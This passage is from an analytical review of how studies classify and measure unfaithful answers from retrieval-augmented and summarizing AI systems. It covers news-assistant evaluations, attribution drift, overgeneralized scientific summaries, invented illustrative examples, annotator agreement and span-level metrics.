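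Causes are harder to trace when a system searches several times, because one bad result can change every later search. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults at known steps and let the system continue. When the fault was in the second or third search, an LLM judge and a method that repaired one step at a time each found the faulty step in fewer than half of the failed runs, even though both had access to the correct answer. The samples were small, with 36 failures for the second search and 21 for the third.

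### An earlier study that recorded both cause and kind

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, recorded both whether the search had failed and what was wrong with the answer sentence. They tested three models on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". When all three used the same web passages, the passages fully supported 95% of sentences by WebGPT, a model trained to answer from web pages, compared with 85% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Alpaca.

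The researchers then examined 107 sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported. They judged 15 of these labels to be mistakes and sorted the other 92 sentences.

| | Facts not in the documents | Documents combined incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contained the answer | 36 | 6 |
| Documents did not contain the answer (retrieval failure) | 41 | 9 |

Facts from outside the documents made up 86% of the errors when the search had succeeded and 82% when it had failed. In this sample, the kind of departure was therefore almost no help in determining whether the search had failed.

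The published summary gives 54% for retrieval failure, 72% for "hallucinated facts" and 14% for incorrect synthesis. The counts show that the first percentage excludes the 15 mistaken labels, while the other two include them. Excluding them from all three gives 54%, 84% and 16%.

Retrieval failures were also more harmful than their 54% share suggests. For GPT-3.5 with WebGPT's documents, 16 of the 25 genuine errors involved documents that lacked the answer. In a separate check of 20 questions, WebGPT's documents were insufficient for only three. These small samples suggest that unsupported sentences were much more likely when the search had failed.

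### Errors that matter to scientists

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) bases its categories on scientists' objections to answers about their own papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions, and a RAG system based on the open model Mixtral answered them. The researchers used the scientists' comments to develop 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis across papers, formatting problems and system failures.

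The scheme separates correctness from completeness, so an answer can be correct but incomplete, or cover every point but get some wrong. In one example, the system correctly listed the four measurements engineers had made of some microphones but omitted details such as the calibration frequency and sound pressure level. The answer might satisfy a general reader, but the scientists considered it misleading without those details. Another scientist asked how certain optical components are made, received a description of their properties and uses, and commented that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

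The system made some errors that matter especially in scholarship, such as inventing journal names and citing page 13 of a ten-page article. Ten other scientists then judged answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist based on the scheme. Only one noticed invented citation details without the checklist, while eight did with it, according to the results table (five according to the text). The checklist probably helped, but the scientists were also reading the answers a second time, and no comparison group reread them without it.

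The researchers left system failures out of the checklist because identifying them requires technical knowledge. One answer was that a paper gave no specific numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8. The scientist could tell that the answer was wrong, but not whether the search had missed the table or the model had failed to use it.

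## News and source documents: opinion and interpretation reported as fact

MEMERAG's annotators marked only 19 of 2,322 sentences as opinions stated as fact, but its passages come from Wikipedia, which contains few opinions to misreport. News articles, interviews and court filings contain many more. Two studies from 2025 tested AI tools on such material, and both found answers that repeated a person's claim without attributing it to that person. A third study measured a similar change in summaries of scientific papers, in which a result from one group of patients becomes a statement about patients in general.

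### A journalist's document collection

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, imitated a reporter's research project. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then wrote five prompts, from broad to specific:

- What are the main arguments for a ban?
- Summarize the discussion in the five most comprehensive documents.
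- Which executive or national orders came up in the court cases?
- Compare the Supreme Court's ruling with a *Washington Post* article about the case.
- List the arguments for a ban in that ruling, with testimony, data and page numbers.

Each tool answered every prompt with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and NotebookLM (a Google research tool that cites its sources) retrieved passages from the collection, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in its prompt.

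One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence. The labels came from a general taxonomy that Vipula Rawte and colleagues published in 2023. Each label gives the type of error, such as a wrong number or date, and grades it as mild, moderate or alarming.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Answers with a departure | 4 (40%) | 6 (40%) | 2 (13%) |
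| Average departures in those answers | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

The paper gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but this looks like a slip, since Gemini was the tool with 15 answers. The counts in the table imply 36 departures, which fits the paper's figure of 14% for the five alarming ones. Half were moderate, meaning false but plausible.

Hagar and colleagues recommend tools like NotebookLM because of its lower rate, but the evidence for this is thin. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as 6 against 2 would still occur about a fifth of the time. The rates also depend heavily on one prompt, a comparison of the ruling with the article, which ChatGPT and Gemini both failed at every collection size. Those failures account for five of their ten faulty answers.

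The types of error are more informative than the rates. Almost none of the departures fitted the taxonomy's specific types, so the annotator filed them under "miscellaneous" and looked for patterns. Two stood out:

- **Unsupported characterizations of a document.** A tool would describe an article as written for a general audience, or a filing as intended for lawyers, when nothing in the text established this.
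- **Attribution drift.** A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and the worries of a person quoted in an article became the tool's own claims. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way.

Both patterns appeared in all three tools, including NotebookLM. There are no counts for either pattern and there was no second annotator, so nobody can tell how many of the 36 departures were lost attributions.

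Several of the departures contained made-up quotations, so Hagar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". In one of the alarming cases, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Hagar and colleagues' argument that existing taxonomies do not capture these faults is true of the one they used, but in 2024 TofuEval already had a category for opinions stated as fact, and its category for extrinsic information would cover the invented audiences.

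### How four assistants answered questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is a much larger study, based on news questions from the public. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, recruited 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and together they covered 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In each prompt, the broadcaster also asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

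The assistants produced their answers in May and June 2025. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 of these answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. A problem counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader on the point in question. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Significant problems (%) | Lesser problems (%) |
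|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Are the facts right? | 17.1 | 31.0 |
| Direct quotes | Do quotations match the source? (1,053 answers with quotations) | 12.2 | 27.6 |
| Sourcing | Do the cited sources support the claims? | 31.3 | 24.8 |
| Opinion versus fact | Is it clear what is opinion, and whose? | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Editorialization | Does the answer add a judgment that readers might attribute to the broadcaster? (2,221 answers) | 6.3 | 13.7 |
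| Context | Does a non-expert get enough to understand the answer? | 13.9 | 31.0 |

Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. Confusing opinion with fact was among the rarer significant problems, but it affected 24% of answers when less serious cases were included. In MEMERAG, the 19 sentences come from at most 1.5% of the answers. The comparison is rough because the journalists also counted opinions attributed to the wrong person and the two studies tested different models. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the sources strongly affect how often answers confuse opinion with fact.

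### Why these rates are not rates of unfaithfulness

In MEMERAG, annotators compared each answer with five known passages, but the news assistants searched the web and chose their own sources. An assistant could therefore report its source faithfully and still be wrong because the source was bad. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, gives an example in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden. Copilot had correctly reported a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but the article was out of date because Sweden had since joined.

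An answer can also present satire as fact. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as evidence. It altered one of the quotations, but even accurate quotations would have misled readers, because they could not tell that the segment was satire.

The sourcing criterion is the closest of the six to faithfulness, but it also penalizes answers without links. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster. The EBU and BBC researchers suspect that the request to use the broadcaster's reporting encouraged this. If so, people who ask a question without that request would see it less often.

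The four assistants' results were much closer on distinguishing opinion from fact, with significant problems in 5.9% to 7.5% of answers. Rates varied more between broadcasters, from 1% to 17%, although they had all asked the same questions. Differences in language or in the journalists' standards may explain some of this variation, but the study does not report how often two journalists agreed. Project teams checked the significant problems the journalists had flagged, which would remove false alarms but not find problems the journalists had missed.

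The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Of the answers it collected, the share that significantly confused opinion with fact fell from 12% in that test to 3% in the later one. The later figure represents only about seven answers, and the BBC had switched from mostly paid versions of the assistants to free ones and asked about fewer fast-moving stories. Even so, a fall this large probably reflects some real improvement.

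The assistants have changed again since then, but newer figures are hard to find. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. The article also reports the EBU's call for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, which gives the union a stake in those results.

### How "X said that P" becomes "P"

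The published examples show several ways for an answer to separate a view from the person who holds it.

| What the source supports | What the assistant wrote | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The politician Alexandr Vondra praised NATO's security guarantees as the best in modern history | NATO's guarantees are the best in modern history (Copilot) | The speaker is missing |
| The White House claims that the tariffs match those of US trading partners | The tariffs match those of US trading partners (Copilot) | The speaker is missing |
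| The researcher Clair Barnes found that climate change had raised the risk of fires in Los Angeles | An analysis by the German broadcaster ZDF found this (Copilot) | The broadcaster has replaced the speaker |
| Ukraine's economy minister called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | President Zelensky called it that (ChatGPT) | Another politician has replaced the speaker |
| The Belgian broadcaster RTBF reported on how Trump set tariffs | Trump's methods were "simplistic, even flawed" (ChatGPT, citing RTBF) | The judgment is new |

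In the first two rows, the fault is easy to overlook because every word of the answer's claim has a basis in the source. But an article that reports "X said that P" supports only the fact that X said it. To conclude P, a reader has to assume that X is right, and the article may give no reason to think so. If the journalist had stated P as fact, the same answer would have been faithful.

Checking whether a claim is true does not show whether the source supports it. The claim about climate change and fires may well be correct, but an answer that omits Barnes's name would still go beyond the article, which only reports Barnes's view. Several economists have disputed the White House's account of the tariffs, so an answer that states that account as fact is probably misleading as well as unsupported. The claim that NATO offers the best guarantees in modern history is an evaluation, so no fact-checker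 could confirm it. In all three cases, naming the source of the claim would help readers decide how much to trust it.

A citation to a news outlet does not identify the speaker whose opinion an answer reports as fact. If Copilot puts a link to Czech Radio after the sentence about NATO, a reader learns where the claim appeared and may conclude that Czech Radio endorses it. The Dutch broadcaster NOS complained that politicians' and climate experts' statements looked like its own reporting. NotebookLM's answers also had citations and still showed attribution drift. Hagar and colleagues advise requiring a passage marker for every claim, which would make such errors quicker to check, but only naming the speaker in the sentence removes them.

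The re-annotation of RAGTruth found a related error, in which answers state inferences as fact by leaving out words such as "might" or "would need to". Like leaving out the name of the person who gave an opinion, this makes the answer more certain than its source.

### Results that outgrow the study

A scientific paper limits a finding to the people, doses and period studied, much as a news report attributes an opinion to its speaker. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often summaries drop these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and checked them for three changes.

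| Change | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a whole category | Among patients having hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats |
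| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease | Doctors should consider the diet for patients with heart disease |

These changes are a form of nuance shift, but coders can identify them by grammar. A coder can see whether a verb is in the present tense without judging how much the meaning has changed. When an independent researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, agreement (kappa) was between 0.79 and 0.95. MEMERAG's annotators, who had to judge changes of nuance by meaning, agreed far less on their fine-grained labels.

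The published percentages understate how often some models broadened a conclusion. They are calculated from all 100 medical abstracts, but 20 already had broad conclusions, so models could broaden only the other 80.

| Conclusions broadened, out of 80 | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
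| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

Some summaries made broad conclusions narrower. With the plain request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this to 3 of the 20 broad conclusions (15%), close to the rate at which it broadened narrow ones, so its errors had no clear direction. ChatGPT-4o also narrowed 3 of the 20 broad conclusions, but it broadened 60% of the narrow ones.

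Asking for accuracy worsened the results of every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies backfires, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the instruction. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

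The grammatical tests are clear, but they count minor and serious changes equally. In the detailed results for the four oldest models, the number of broadened conclusions always equals the number of changes from past to present tense, so the combined score for these models was in effect a count of tense changes. Some of those changes matter little. In one published example of overgeneralization, a summary says bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, where the abstract said "was associated". A more serious example concerns an operation for blocked leg arteries. The abstract called it safe and reported that surgeons could perform it successfully, while DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

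Tense may also explain part of the difference between models and people. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. But medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, and the experts may have been following that convention.

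Leaving out a limit on a finding can make it look weaker as well as stronger. According to one of ChatGPT's answers in the news study, climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, scientists recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found an effect in 25 of those, or 86%.

### When a short answer can leave the speaker out

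A defender of these tools could reply that a concise answer has to leave something out, and that nobody wants "according to" in every sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree, acknowledging that broad statements are normal in science when the evidence supports them, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them, not only what happened to the patients in the trial.

Brevity can explain only part of this problem, because accurate wording may take few or no extra words. "Coffee did not increase" is as short as "coffee does not increase", and "the White House says" adds four words. Copilot wrote the shortest answers in the news study, and 23% of them had significant problems with missing context, compared with about 10% for the other assistants. Yet it had the lowest rate of confusing opinion with fact among the four, at 5.9%. Shorter answers contain fewer opinions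 to misreport, so Copilot may not have been more careful with each one, but its results show that an assistant can be brief without losing attribution unusually often.

Leaving out the speaker is sometimes harmless. If a railway's spokesperson announces that a line will close on Sunday, "the line will close on Sunday" loses almost nothing, because the railway decides when its lines close and nobody disputes the date. The surrounding text can also show that a claim is someone's argument. In their broadest prompt, Hagar and colleagues asked for the main arguments for banning TikTok. Under a heading such as "Arguments for a ban", the line "TikTok gives China access to Americans' data" reads as an argument that supporters make. An annotator judging that sentence alone might still mark it as an opinion stated as fact.

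The same line would be a fault in an answer to their most specific prompt, which asked for testimony and page numbers, because the reporter wants to know who made the argument. The speaker's name also matters when other people dispute the claim, when the speaker has a stake in it, or when the claim is a prediction or a value judgment.

When a summary of a scientific result leaves out a limit, the omission matters if it could change what the reader does. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, some of whom were also taking the diabetes medicines metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. Someone who only wants to know what the drug is for loses little, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it for years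 needs to know that the result covers only 26 weeks.

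## How the schemes' categories overlap

One of the invented migraine passages includes the conclusion that the drug Lumerol "may prevent migraines in adults". Suppose an answer drops the "may" and states that Lumerol prevents migraines. TofuEval's linguists would call this a tense/modality error, and MEMERAG's annotators a nuance shift. Yu and colleagues, who re-annotated RAGTruth, have a category for inferences stated as fact. A TREC assessor would grade how much of the sentence the passage supports, and a FaithBench annotator would also decide whether a reader would mind the change.

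The labels differ partly because the schemes answer four different questions about a departure:

- How does the statement relate to the context?
- How did the wording or logic change?
- What caused the error?
- How much does the error matter?

### Several questions in one list

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov compare the labels of many benchmarks, and the table follows their comparison where possible. They do not cover MEMERAG, TREC, the EBU and BBC news study, or the scheme by Leung and colleagues, so the table places the labels from these four by their definitions.

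| Scheme | Relation to the context | Change in wording or logic | Cause | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval | Extrinsic information, contradiction | Mis-referencing, opinion as fact, reasoning error, tense/modality error, nuanced meaning shift | – | – |
| MEMERAG | Added information, contradiction | Mis-referencing, opinion as fact, wrong reasoning, nuance shift | – | – |
| RAGTruth | Conflict, baseless information | – | Flag for an empty field in a business record | Evident or subtle (in part), flag for content that may be true |
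| TREC | Full, partial or no support | – | – | – |
| FaithBench | Intrinsic, extrinsic | – | – | Benign, unwanted |
| Leung and colleagues | Fabricated content | Misinterpretation, numerical error, chronological inconsistency | Chunking, retrieval and reranking errors, parametric overreliance | – |
| Taxonomy used by Hagar and colleagues | Intrinsic, extrinsic | Wrong numbers, dates, places and others | – | Mild, moderate, alarming |
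| EBU and BBC | Sourcing | Opinion versus fact, altered quotations | – | Significant or lesser problem |

TofuEval and MEMERAG each use a single list of categories to record both how a statement relates to the passages and how it went wrong. The same sentence can therefore fit both "contradiction", which describes its relation to the passages, and "wrong reasoning", which describes the error.

The table leaves out FaithBench's "questionable" and MEMERAG's "challenging to determine" because these labels record an annotator's doubt and don't answer any of the four questions.

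No scheme covers all four questions. The taxonomy that Hagar and colleagues used comes closest, because it records each error's relation, type and severity. But almost none of the departures they found fitted its specific types, so covering more questions does not guarantee useful answers.

### Labels that only partly match

Belikova and Rykov group similar labels from different schemes. Conflict-like errors include RAGTruth's "conflict", FaithBench's "intrinsic" and TofuEval's "contradiction". Unsupported additions include RAGTruth's "baseless information", FaithBench's "extrinsic" and TofuEval's "extrinsic information". They describe these correspondences as "many-to-many rather than exact equivalences".

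RAGTruth's "conflict" category corresponds to several of TofuEval's types. RAGTruth counts a wrong number as a conflict, while TofuEval counts a wrong sum of job cuts as a reasoning error. The answer about 3D ultrasounds gives the weeks for good pictures as the weeks for the best ones, which RAGTruth labels an evident conflict. In TofuEval it could be mis-referencing, because the weeks belong to a different claim, or a nuanced meaning shift, because "good" became "best".

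The categories for additions do not match exactly either. FaithBench's "extrinsic" covers only additions that are not factual, while TofuEval's "extrinsic information" also covers true ones, apart from common knowledge. Belikova and Rykov also list FActScore's "unsupported" label among the additions. FActScore checks a text one fact at a time and has no separate label for contradictions, so its "unsupported" facts must include some contradictions.

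Sometimes one scheme has a label that would be useful in another. ANAH, a benchmark annotated sentence by sentence, has a "No Fact" label for sentences with nothing to check. That label would have fit "Here are some examples:", which a MEMERAG annotator marked as a contradiction.

### Four hard cases

The two migraine passages can illustrate where the categories overlap. Attacks fell by at least half in 96 of the 240 adults on Lumerol and 54 of the 180 on Tavazine. The Tavazine group had far more frequent migraines at the start.

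| Sentence in the answer | Problem | Competing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lumerol prevents migraines in adults. | The passage has "may prevent" | Nuance shift, inference stated as fact |
| In the two trials, 160 patients had at most half as many attacks as before. | 96 + 54 = 150 | Wrong reasoning, contradiction |
| The Tavazine trial had 240 patients. | It had 180, and the Lumerol trial had 240 | Mis-referencing, contradiction |
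| A smaller share of patients improved on Tavazine because they had more frequent migraines. | The passages give both facts but do not connect them | Added information, wrong reasoning |

A scheme can settle such cases with a priority rule that tells annotators which label to prefer. It can also allow several labels per sentence, as TofuEval does, or have annotators label smaller pieces of text.

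A priority rule is enough to classify the dropped "may". Annotators could choose "nuance shift" whenever restoring a hedge would make the sentence acceptable. Recording both labels would add little, because both describe the same missing word and need the same correction. Marking smaller units would not help either, since an annotator who marks only "prevents" still has to choose a category for it. Two labels would be useful if the answer also left out a speaker. For example, if the passage had quoted Reis as saying that Lumerol "might" work, an editor would have to restore both the name and the hedge.

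The wrong total is a contradiction because the passages imply 150. "Wrong reasoning" is also plausible, but it describes a process the annotator cannot see. The model may have added the numbers incorrectly or never added them. A workable rule is to use "contradiction" when a passage states the correct number and "wrong reasoning" when a reader has to calculate it. Allowing both labels would keep the total in the count of contradictions and show a developer that it involved a calculation. Labeling smaller units helps only if the answer includes the numbers behind the total, as in "96 patients improved on Lumerol and 54 on Tavazine, or 160 in total". An annotator could then accept the first two numbers and reject the third.

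The order of priority changes the results more for the swapped trial. Another swap is the claim "No patients dropped out of the Tavazine trial." The Lumerol passage reports that nobody dropped out, but the Tavazine passage does not mention dropouts, so the claim is undetermined. If contradiction takes priority, the two swaps get different labels although the model made the same kind of mistake in both. If mis-referencing takes priority, they get the same label, but the error in the number of patients no longer counts as a contradiction.

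In MEMERAG, annotators marked 175 contradictions and 54 cases of mis-referencing. If they had chosen contradiction whenever both labels fit, its count could have risen to as many as 229, or from 24% to 31% of unsupported sentences, without any change in the answers. Allowing both labels would avoid this problem. Labeling units smaller than a sentence creates another problem, because an annotator could mark either "240" or "Tavazine" as the wrong word, so two annotators who both understood the error could mark spans that don't overlap.

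The causal link could be classed as an addition, because it is missing from the passages, or as a reasoning error, because the passages do not support that conclusion. It counts as a reasoning error under TofuEval's rules, because Liyan Tang and colleagues define that category to include an incorrect relation between two facts from the source.

Splitting this sentence into claims can hide the error. The passage supports both "A smaller share of patients improved on Tavazine" and "they had more frequent migraines", so an annotator who checks only these two claims would pass the whole sentence. The error is in the word "because", so the causal link needs to be a separate claim.

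### What existing priority rules do

MEMERAG's flow chart works somewhat like a priority rule, but agreement on the fine-grained labels was still low. Two annotators who answer an early question differently will follow different branches.

FaithBench states that a summary takes the worst label given to any span in it, but its ranking of the labels mixes how harmful a departure is with how sure the annotator is that there is one. It ranks a questionable span, which may not be a departure at all, as worse than a clear but benign departure. A summary with one of each is therefore labelled questionable, even though the annotator was certain that it departed from the passage. In an early version of the paper, Bao and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a better taxonomy for borderline cases.

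### Agreeing on the verdict but not the category

Annotators can agree almost perfectly on which sentences to reject and still disagree about why. In this invented example, annotators A and B each label the same 100 sentences.

| | B: supported | B: added information | B: contradiction | B: wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: added information** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
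| **A: contradiction** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **A: wrong reasoning** | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The two annotators agree on whether to accept or reject 96 of the 100 sentences, accepting 70 and rejecting 26, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. But they choose the same category for only 11 of the 26 sentences they both reject, with a kappa of 0.22. Kappa over all four labels and all 100 sentences is 0.59, which looks respectable mainly because the annotators agree about the supported sentences.

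The disagreement is lopsided. Nine times, B sees added information where A sees wrong reasoning, and the reverse never happens. Each annotator would therefore publish a different picture of the same answers:

| Share of rejected sentences (%) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Added information | 25 | 68 |
| Contradiction | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong reasoning | 50 | 7 |

A developer using A's labels would work on the model's reasoning, while one using B's would try to stop it adding facts. If A had labelled English answers and B had labelled Hindi ones, readers might conclude that the model reasons badly in English and invents facts in Hindi. The differences between languages that Cruz Blandón and colleagues report could likewise reflect who labelled the answers.

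Low agreement does not always distort the totals. Annotators A and B each mark seven contradictions but agree on only four, so each marks three that the other does not. Their totals match, but the labels of individual sentences are unreliable. This matters when researchers test an LLM judge, because they score it one sentence at a time.

TofuEval shows the opposite pattern, with more agreement on the type than on the verdict, because its linguists worked from written explanations.

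### Where an error starts and ends

Even annotators who agree on the category can mark nested spans. For the dropped "may", one might mark "prevents" and another the whole sentence. Belikova and Rykov found that 22.3% of differing pairs were nested in the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of markings, or about 11 per answer. The other pairs differed in other ways, such as overlapping only partly, so nesting explains only part of the disagreement.

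Nesting matters because common measures treat it as an error. Belikova and Rykov propose an alternative, Span Coverage F1:

$$\text{Span Coverage F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside a span marked by an annotator, and *R* is the share of the annotator's spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans. Character F1 is based on the number of characters that both markings share. These measures treat the dropped "may" differently.

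| Detector marks | Annotator marks | Exact match | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prevents | Lumerol prevents migraines in adults | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Lumerol prevents migraines in adults | prevents | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Belikova and Rykov then applied the measures to the human annotators. They treated each annotator's markings in turn as a detector's output and scored them against either the text that a majority of the other annotators had marked or all the text that any of the others had marked.

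| Average score for a held-out annotator | Against the majority | Against all marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (F1) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The same human markings score from 0.07 to 0.75. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.29 would do about as well as a person on this dataset, even though the score looks low.

Span Coverage F1 is easy to exploit. In one test, marking a single character inside each reference span produced a perfect score, although the marks covered only 3.1% of the reference text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the score alongside a measure of overlap.

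The unit of annotation also affects which category looks most common. If an answer replaces "may prevent" with "prevents" and adds "caused nausea in some patients", it has one nuance shift and one addition. Counted by characters, the addition makes up 30 of the 38 marked characters, or 79%. If both errors occur in one sentence and the scheme allows one label per sentence, annotators can record only one of them.

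Smaller units can make the boundaries more consistent. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that breaks a sentence into facts of increasing detail. In the paper's example, the context describes enoki as a mushroom cultivated in China, but the answer has "northern China". The program accepts "cultivated in China", rejects "cultivated in northern China" and marks only "northern", the word added in the second fact.

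When a fact fails, the program marks the object of the verb or the newly added part of it. This rule would settle the swapped-trial case by marking "240 patients". It works less well for the dropped "may", where it would probably mark "migraines" even though the error is in the verb.

Annotators agree only moderately on exact spans. When two people marked 100 of the dataset's long answers, Rykov and colleagues found a character-level Cohen's kappa of 0.58. Against the agreed human labels, their automatic labels had an F1 of 0.87 for whole sentences but 0.57 for spans.

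Some apparent disagreements about span boundaries are large. In Huang and Lane's benchmark, when GPT-5-mini's markings overlapped with human ones, those that were too long had 23 extra words on average, and those that were too short lacked 31. Such a difference can be a whole sentence. It arises partly because some datasets favour the shortest possible span and others a broad one. Huang and Lane expect the ranking of detectors to stay the same despite these differences, but they do not test this.

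### Three categories and thirteen subcategories

To pool their six datasets, Huang and Lane reduced every label to "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". This discards the original categories and requires deciding whether a benign span is an error.

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, tried to keep the categories instead. They combined distinctions from RAGTruth, from FAVA (a scheme for factual errors) and from research on errors in computer code. Each marked span gets one of three categories:

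- **Contradiction:** it conflicts with the context, for example through a wrong value, date or relationship.
- **Unsupported addition:** it adds a claim, detail or behaviour that the context never states.
- **Fabricated reference:** it names something that does not appear in the context, such as a person, a section or a command.

It also gets one of thirteen subcategories, which describe the affected part of the answer: entity, temporal, numerical, relational, identifier, value, section, attribute, claim, behaviour, subjective, elaboration or unspecified.

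Separating the two levels improves on a single mixed list because an annotator can record that a number is wrong without choosing between "numerical" and "contradiction". The categories still overlap. "A 2023 trial in Spain confirmed the result" names a trial that is absent from the migraine passages and also adds a claim about its result, so it fits both the last two categories. The swapped trial is clearly a contradiction, but its subcategory could be numerical, value, entity or relational.

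The scheme also has no clear place for some faults that TofuEval and MEMERAG label separately. It has no subcategory for wrong reasoning or for certainty, so the dropped "may" could be labelled "claim" or "unspecified". These omissions make sense for code, where an invented command name matters more than a missing hedge, but they make less sense for answers about medicine or news.

The researchers trained a small model, based on Qwen3.5-2B, to find and label the spans.

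| What the model had to get right | F1 |
|---|---|
| The span | 0.689 |
| The span and its category | 0.585 |
| The span and its subcategory | 0.468 |

Dividing the lower scores by the first suggests that the model assigned the right category to about 85% of the text it correctly located, and the right subcategory to about 68%. Kovács and colleagues report that "claim", "elaboration", "value" and "relational" can overlap in ordinary prose.

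These figures do not measure how well people would agree. For most of the data, another language model made a small change to a correct answer, following an instruction such as "contradiction, numerical". That instruction became the true label, whether or not a reader would have chosen it. In the most careful check, of 2,038 code examples, the researchers corrected 2 categories but tightened 235 span boundaries. The categories may have needed few corrections because the errors were made to fit them. Errors that models make on their own could be much harder to classify.

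### Labels for kinds of support

Most schemes sort errors into categories but treat supported statements as one group. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose classifying supported statements too, so that readers can see how an answer uses its sources. All of their provisional kinds of support can occur in answers about the Lumerol trial.

| Kind of support | Statement |
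|---|---|
| Direct quotation | The results "suggest that Lumerol may prevent migraines in adults". |
| Paraphrase | The trial had 240 adult patients. |
| Deduction | Attacks fell by at least half in 40% of the patients. |
| Induction | Lumerol would probably be followed by fewer attacks in some other adults too. |
| Support that depends on an assumption | All the patients were at least 18. |

The last statement holds only if "adult" means 18 or over. A reader given more specific labels than "supported" could skip the quotation, check the arithmetic in the deduction and think harder about the final two statements.

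Sarkar and colleagues suggest testing whether trained annotators can tell each category from the others and whether the distinction matters to a reader. The second test is easy to pass here, but the first may not be. MEMERAG separates direct paraphrases from logical conclusions, and its annotators often disagreed about the kind of support. Sarkar and colleagues have proposed a study of annotator agreement but do not yet have results.

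They also recognize that assumptions could multiply without limit, because almost any inference depends on something unstated. At some point, a statement that depends on an assumption counts as added information rather than as supported. Most readers would accept a statement that assumes adults are at least 18, but not one that assumes patients who stay in a trial have no side effects. Labels for kinds of support would make this boundary easier to see, but someone would still have to decide where it lies.

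### Few reliable labels or many informative ones

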